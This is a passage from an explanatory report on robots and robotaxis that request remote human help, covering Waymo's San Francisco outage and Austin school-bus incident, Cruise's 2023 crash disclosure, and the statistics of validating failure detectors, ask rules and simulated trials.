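Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of the fleet. It also told San Francisco's supervisors that it had created a system to handle urgent problems first. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but each crossing without confirmation removes a chance to catch an error. In its account, Waymo describes the 7,000 crossings as successful but gives no error rate for those the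 cars made on their own.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says he thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and many requests for help would then never reach a person.

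### Austin, January 2026: the answer was wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a car that asked for help. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt.

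A test on recorded runs would count the car's request as justified. But the car had already stopped correctly, so the help may have turned a lawful stop into a violation. The rescued share used in live trials does not account for this possibility.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images. A missing license seems unlikely, because Waymo's exemption from that requirement applies to staff overseas. An average network delay of 150 milliseconds would make little difference when the bus is standing still. The agent may have misread the image or the question, and may have thought an active signal less likely after seeing other drivers pass the bus.

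The operators told the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That protection is weakest where the car most needs help, because a car that cannot tell whether the signals are active lacks the information it needs to reject a wrong answer. It can still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Let q be the car's probability that the signals are active, and e the chance that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

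qe / (qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)).

If e is 2 percent, a car that initially put the chance that the signals were active at 50 percent should lower it to 2 percent. A car that started at 95 percent should lower it only to 28 percent, and should stay where it is and ask someone else. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's own estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can judge which case this was.

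The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December 2025, Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses in Texas at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The recall came before the wrong answer of January 12, so it was not a remedy for that error. Violations continued after the recall, with further cases on January 14 and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, on March 25.

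The case also illustrates the risk that a robot that learns from help will learn wrong answers. If Waymo's software had treated every answer as correct, as RECAP does with every correction, it would have stored "drive on" as the right response to a stopped school bus.

### When pausing is itself dangerous

An ask rule usually treats a pause as the safe choice. Whether it is safe depends on where the robot stops and how long it waits. Let p be the chance that continuing is a mistake, H the harm if it is, c the harm per minute of standing still and w the wait in minutes. If the person's answer will be right, asking is better only when

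pH > cw.

For an arm holding a ring over a table, c is close to zero, so the arm can ask at the slightest doubt, but for a car stopped in front of a fire station, c is large. The wait, w, matters as much as c. If w rises from 1 minute to 13, the car should ask only when p is 13 times as high. A fixed threshold does not adjust for this. Raising the threshold whenever the queue is long would shorten the waits, but it would also produce more missed requests on the days when conditions are unusual. The robot may also not know c, since a stalled car cannot always detect that an ambulance needs the lane.

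Vehicle designers try to reduce c by moving the car out of traffic. They call the result a minimal risk condition, though Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. Cruise's car was attempting this maneuver when it dragged the pedestrian. Pulling over requires a correct picture of the surroundings, which a car that needs help may not have. Markey's office similarly notes that companies whose cars pull over when the connection fails assume the car can do so without guidance.

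Staying still can also cause harm. The Cruise car came to its final stop with a tire on the woman's leg, and a truck that stops in a freeway lane could be hit from behind. Designers therefore need to test the fallback separately from the ask rule, by leaving requests unanswered on a closed track or in simulation and checking where the vehicle stops.

### Errors that leave no record

A log of requests omits the times a robot should have asked for help but didn't, and there may be no other sign of the resulting mistakes. Aurora's reviews of assistance sessions, for example, can reveal poor answers and unnecessary requests, but not cases where the truck failed to open a session it needed.

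The school-bus violations are unusual because they were recorded independently of the cars, whereas most mistakes, such as crossing a dark intersection a little too early, are not. The bus in the January 12 incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district reported the violations. Investigators could match such footage with the cars' logs to count how many violations were silent errors, in which the car never asked for help, and how many followed a wrong answer from remote assistance. So far, NTSB has described the exchange with remote assistance only for the January 12 incident.

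Regulators can receive an incomplete account of even a serious accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's conduct after the 2023 crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. More than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In their first meetings with regulators, Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging and relied on a video that a poor internet connection probably obscured. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found no proof of intent to mislead. A near miss with no injury or police report would be unlikely to prompt an investigation of that size, and the number of near misses in these fleets is unknown.

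The intervention rate can fall for two very different reasons, though operators can cite a fall as a sign of progress. The table shows an invented fleet that makes 10,000 trips a year.

| | Trips needing help | Justified requests | False alarms | All requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 20 |
| Second year, better driving | 50 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
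| Second year, higher threshold | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Requests fall by half in both versions of the second year. Missed requests also fall by half if the driving improves, but they triple if the threshold for asking is raised. An operator that publishes only the number of requests cannot show which has happened. Waymo's update after the power cut could have either effect, or some of both. Moving to easier routes would also lower the request rate, without any change to the robot.

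In human-gated systems, the intervention rate also depends on the person, who may intervene less after coming to trust the robot or losing concentration. Liu and colleagues' results for Sirius are more convincing than a falling rate alone because they include how often each new policy succeeded without help. A robotaxi operator can't let its cars fail on the road just to measure how often they do, but it could have people review a random sample of driving in which the car made no request and publish the number of errors they find alongside the number of requests.

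## How many trials a claim of reliability needs

An operator who reviews a random sample of driving and finds no missed requests cannot conclude that the fleet never misses one, because the sample may have been too small to include any. Likewise, a perfect score in trials, such as ThriftyDAgger's 20 successes in 20 runs with human help, does not show that a system never fails. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result.

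### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n successes in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 runs, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the limit is 13.9 percent. A robot that fails in nearly one run in seven would still succeed in all 20 runs about 5 percent of the time. For the cable task, where the robot succeeded in all 15 runs, the limit is 18.1 percent.

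These limits apply to failures with help. The trials provide less evidence about missed requests, because the robot needed help in only some of the runs. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 73 percent of runs, so it probably needed help in about five of the 20. With five rescues in five such runs, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 45 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). On the cable task, where the robot needed help in about three runs, the limit is 63 percent.

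A common approximation gives a margin of error around the observed success rate p̂:

± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, calculates the margin of error for typical sample sizes. With 10 runs, the margin is about 30 percentage points near 50 percent success and 19 points near 90 percent. With 100 runs, it shrinks to about 10 and 6 points. The formula fails for a perfect score. If a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 runs, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the robot could still fail in later runs. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on VLA models. The papers typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

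Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) give the tightest possible lower limit on a success rate in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colors. At 95 percent confidence, the lower limits on its success rate were 3.5 percent and 64.1 percent. A user who requires 60 percent success could therefore accept the robot when the other objects are not red, but only for tables like the one in the test.

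The method gains its precision by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, so two laboratories with identical results can report different limits. For 20 successes in 20 runs, a random number of 0 gives the usual upper limit of 13.9 percent on the failure rate, and 0.5 gives 10.9 percent. A random number above 0.95, which occurs one time in 20, gives a limit of zero. The procedure is still correct 95 percent of the time on average, but the usual limit is a better basis for a safety decision.

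### Showing that few requests go unmade

To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot misses fewer than 1 percent of the requests it should make, a designer needs enough clean runs that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

That means 299 runs in which the robot needed help, without a single miss. If the robot fails in 5 percent of its runs when working alone, collecting 299 such cases takes about 299/0.05 = 5,980 runs.

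| Miss rate to rule out | Runs needing help, no misses | Runs needing help, one miss | All runs if 5% need help and there are no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 59,900 |

At three minutes per run, 5,980 runs take about 300 hours. The number of failures also varies by chance, so a designer who wants to be 95 percent sure of getting 299 should plan for about 6,550 runs. A better robot takes longer to test, and one that fails in only 1 percent of runs needs about 29,900 runs to support the same claim. The runs have to be shadow runs, so the designer must let 299 failures happen.

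A robot that meets the standard may still fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, its chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22 percent. If its miss rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A successful test also can't end early, because a robot with a 1 percent miss rate has slightly more than a 5 percent chance of getting through 298 cases without a miss.

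### What an alarm is worth

A supervisor also needs to know how likely an alarm is to be right, which depends on how often the robot fails. A detector that catches 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of successful runs would produce the following alarms in 1,000 runs.

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | All alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
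| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 108 | 8% |

The robot now fails one-fifth as often, but the detector raises only 23 percent fewer alarms, and 11 of every 12 are false. Because the robot has improved, a smaller share of the same detector's requests are correct, so they are less worth answering. To keep 32 percent of alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1.9 percent, which would give 19 false alarms for every 9 correct ones.

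Published precision figures can therefore mislead, because researchers often choose tasks on which the robot fails a lot. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (share of runs that fail / share that succeed).

On familiar tasks, 93 percent of the alarms from VLA-TuG, the detector built by Podolinsky and colleagues, were correct, giving odds of 13.3. About 58 percent of the runs failed, giving odds of 1.38. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of recall to false-alarm rate of about 9.6. If the same robot failed in only 5 percent of runs, the odds of failure would be 0.053. The odds that an alarm was correct would then be 9.6 × 0.053, or 0.51, so only about a third of the alarms would be correct. The guaranteed precision at their 15 percent setting would fall from 58 to 5 percent.

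### Why steps are not separate trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but steps within one run are not independent. If glare hides the edge of a cup, the robot may be wrongly confident at steps 40, 41 and 42 for the same reason. Suppose a robot makes no mistake in 20 runs of 100 steps each. If all 2,000 steps were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.15 percent per step. At the other extreme, if all the steps in a run succeeded or failed together, the evidence would amount to 20 trials, and the limit would be 13.9 percent.

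Between these extremes, statisticians often estimate an effective number of trials. For R runs of m steps and a correlation ρ between steps in the same run, it is

Rm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 steps are worth about 40 independent ones.

Arkhangelskiy had a robot arm move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, many items per run. The items in a run shared the same starting arrangement and lighting, so he calculated uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The software repeatedly draws a random set of the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, recalculates the result for each set, and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of results. Resampling single items gave ranges that were too narrow. The method doesn't work for a perfect record, because every resample of 20 successful runs is also perfect.

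In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from the state the earlier jobs left behind. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or modeling the dependence between jobs, and warns that standard corrections for grouped data can be unreliable with few runs.

Whole runs can also depend on one another. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes, and Vincent and colleagues add daylight that fades during the tests. Repeating the same starting position creates a similar problem. Fifty runs from five positions can support a claim about those five, but they are much weaker evidence about all the positions the robot will meet.

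### Choosing and testing on the same data

If a designer has 20 failed runs and sets the alarm threshold just below the lowest peak score among them, the detector will catch all 20, even if its scores are random numbers. It will miss about one in 21 new failures, by the rank argument behind conformal prediction, so its recall is about 95 percent on average, not 100 percent. A random score would also trigger an alarm in nearly every successful run, but recall doesn't measure false alarms.

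The distortion grows when the designer chooses among several detectors. Suppose ten detectors each have a true miss rate of 13.9 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of catching all 20 failures. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

A designer who reports only the winner would then wrongly claim a miss rate below 13.9 percent in 40 percent of cases rather than 5 percent. Detectors tested on the same runs tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

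The usual remedy is to separate the data. Podolinsky and colleagues divided the runs of familiar tasks into 65 percent for training, 15 percent for choosing the best version, 10 percent for setting the threshold and 10 percent for testing. Alternatively, a designer comparing ten detectors can use a stricter test, dividing the 5 percent risk by ten and requiring 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.005. This takes 528 failures without a miss instead of 299, but the result holds for whichever detector the designer picks.

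Restarting a failed test has the same effect. If the designer starts counting again after each miss without fixing anything, a robot with a 1 percent miss rate has about a 14 percent chance of passing within three attempts. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first run.

### Comparing two robots without a fixed number of runs

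A designer often wants to know whether a new policy or ask rule is better than the old one. *Physical AI* notes that success rates of 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials may differ only by chance. With a conventional test, the designer can't simply add trials when the result is unclear, because each time they test the data again, they add another chance of a false positive.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets the designer check the results repeatedly during the trials. The designer chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion. The software spreads this risk evenly over the trials, then calculates in advance whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts.

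They compared two versions of a towel-folding policy over 50 runs each, and the earlier version succeeded in 56 percent and the later one in 92 percent. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 runs per version, depending on the maximum number of runs allowed. But when they compared two VLA models that put a carrot on a plate, with success rates of 68 and 76 percent, STEP was still undecided after 100 runs each. If those were the true rates, a reliable decision would require allowing about 500 runs per model. An engineer who finds no significant difference between two versions after 100 runs has therefore not shown that they are equally reliable.

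STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

X ← X · (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)),

where r is each policy's score and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software sets before seeing the results. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The designer can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and keep the risk of a false positive at 5 percent. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a trial in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins without a loss bring X to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, which is enough.

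On existing data, N-SCORE needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests of fixed size, and up to 50 percent fewer than earlier sequential tests that used only success and failure. However, a finer score can change what the test compares. If a designer gives partial credit for late requests, one ask rule could beat another by asking slightly earlier in most runs, even if it fails to ask at all more often.

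Arkhangelskiy's method has a similar limitation. He compares how long robots take to finish each item, counting unrecoverable failures as infinitely long. This distinguished two VLA models with 25 runs per object. He estimates that a test based on success alone would need 600 to 1,500 paired runs per object to detect a five-point difference. But a difference in completion times doesn't show which robot fails less often.

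### When simulated runs can stand in for real ones

Simulation makes thousands of runs affordable, but a simulator can be wrong about the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a small number of paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same situation in reality and in simulation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

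real success ≈ average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the simulated robot succeeds in 80 percent of runs but does 10 points better than the real robot in the paired ones, the estimate is 70 percent. The confidence interval is valid under three main conditions:

- The situations are independent draws from the same mix as in actual use.
- The situations for the real trials are a random selection from that mix.
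- The scores have fixed upper and lower limits.

Validity doesn't guarantee a saving. The simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. In terms of the correlation ρ between paired results and their standard deviations σ, this requires

ρ > σ_sim / (2σ_real).

If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

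Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up objects, using 60 paired objects or situations and hundreds to thousands of additional simulations. The method saved over 25 percent of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20 percent when it was 0.59, and none when it was about zero. Sixty pairs are too few to measure the correlation well, since an observed value of 0.59 is compatible with true values from about 0.40 to 0.73. A designer may therefore not know in advance whether simulation will help. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that distinguishing two correlations takes several hundred pairs.

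The robot experiments also met the first condition only approximately. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated objects came from a separate library. Badithela and colleagues removed simulated objects that had no real counterpart, but the real and simulated objects were still not sampled from the same distribution.

*Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired trials in a related way for self-driving cars and four-legged robots, and scales the simulated results by how well they predict the real ones. In principle, this reduces the variance of the estimate whenever the two are correlated at all, but Badithela and colleagues found that the confidence intervals from one method of this kind could become less reliable as they added simulations.

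Rare failures are harder to check. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 94 percent chance of not appearing in 60 real trials (0.999⁶⁰). In that case, the paired trials can't show whether the simulator reproduces it. In the simulator, a designer can make rare events common and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues cite its use in testing self-driving cars.

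For example, suppose an object slips in 1 of 1,000 real runs. The designer makes it slip in half of 10,000 simulated runs and gives each of these a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the robot misses a necessary request in 200 of them and in none of the others, the estimated rate is

200 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 4 missed requests per 100,000 runs.

Ordinary simulation would have produced about 10 slips and probably no misses. But the estimate can be no more accurate than the assumed frequency of slips and the simulated physics of slipping.

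To test an ask rule, the simulator also has to produce alarms in the same situations as the real world. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar images may go off constantly in simulation because everything looks slightly artificial, or fail to go off because the simulator omits the reflections that set it off in reality. The paired trials therefore have to compare when the robot asks for help as well as whether it succeeds.

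### What carries over after retraining

A confidence limit applies only to the version of the robot that was tested, so retraining makes both the limit and the alarm threshold out of date. The towel-folding policy's failure rate, for example, fell from 44 to 8 percent within one training run. Even if a detector's recall had stayed at 90 percent and its false-alarm rate at 10 percent, the share of its alarms that were correct would have fallen from 88 to 44 percent.

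Recomputing the detector takes little time. Podolinsky and colleagues trained VLA-TuG in 6.8 seconds and set its threshold in under 2 milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into collecting new runs to calibrate and test it. ThriftyDAgger retrains after every run, so each version makes only one run during learning. If the robot needed help in 299 of these runs and asked every time, the record would support a claim about the average miss rate across the versions, but not about the latest one. To support a claim about a single version, the designer has to freeze it before testing it.

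Tests of the arm's ability to hold still, the emergency stop or the network delay remain valid after retraining if the new policy uses the same hardware in the same way. Recordings of old failures can reveal a problem with the new detector if it misses one of them. Catching them all does not establish a miss rate, because the new policy will fail in different places. The recordings are also no longer an independent test once the designer uses them for training or to set a threshold.

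A designer could count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If that fraction is one half, 299 clean cases from the previous version reduce the number of new ones required from 299 to 150. But choosing the fraction requires judging how much retraining changed the robot, which the designer cannot learn from the old data. If the true miss rate has risen to 1.5 percent, the robot has about a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing the 1 percent test with 150 new cases, compared with about 1 percent with 299.

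Paired trials are a more defensible way to use old results when estimating overall success. The old version replaces the simulator in Badithela and colleagues' formula, and the new version attempts a random sample of the same starting situations. Suppose the old version succeeded in 90 percent of 1,000 runs. In 100 further pairs, the new version succeeds three times where the old one failed and fails once where the old one succeeded. The new version's estimated success rate is then 92 percent, about as precise as an estimate from 150 new runs instead of 100.

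The gain is smaller if the same start often leads to different outcomes, as it did in the simulated experiments by Keller and colleagues described earlier. It is even smaller for missed requests, because only runs in which the new version needs help count, and the old results don't reliably show which runs those will be.
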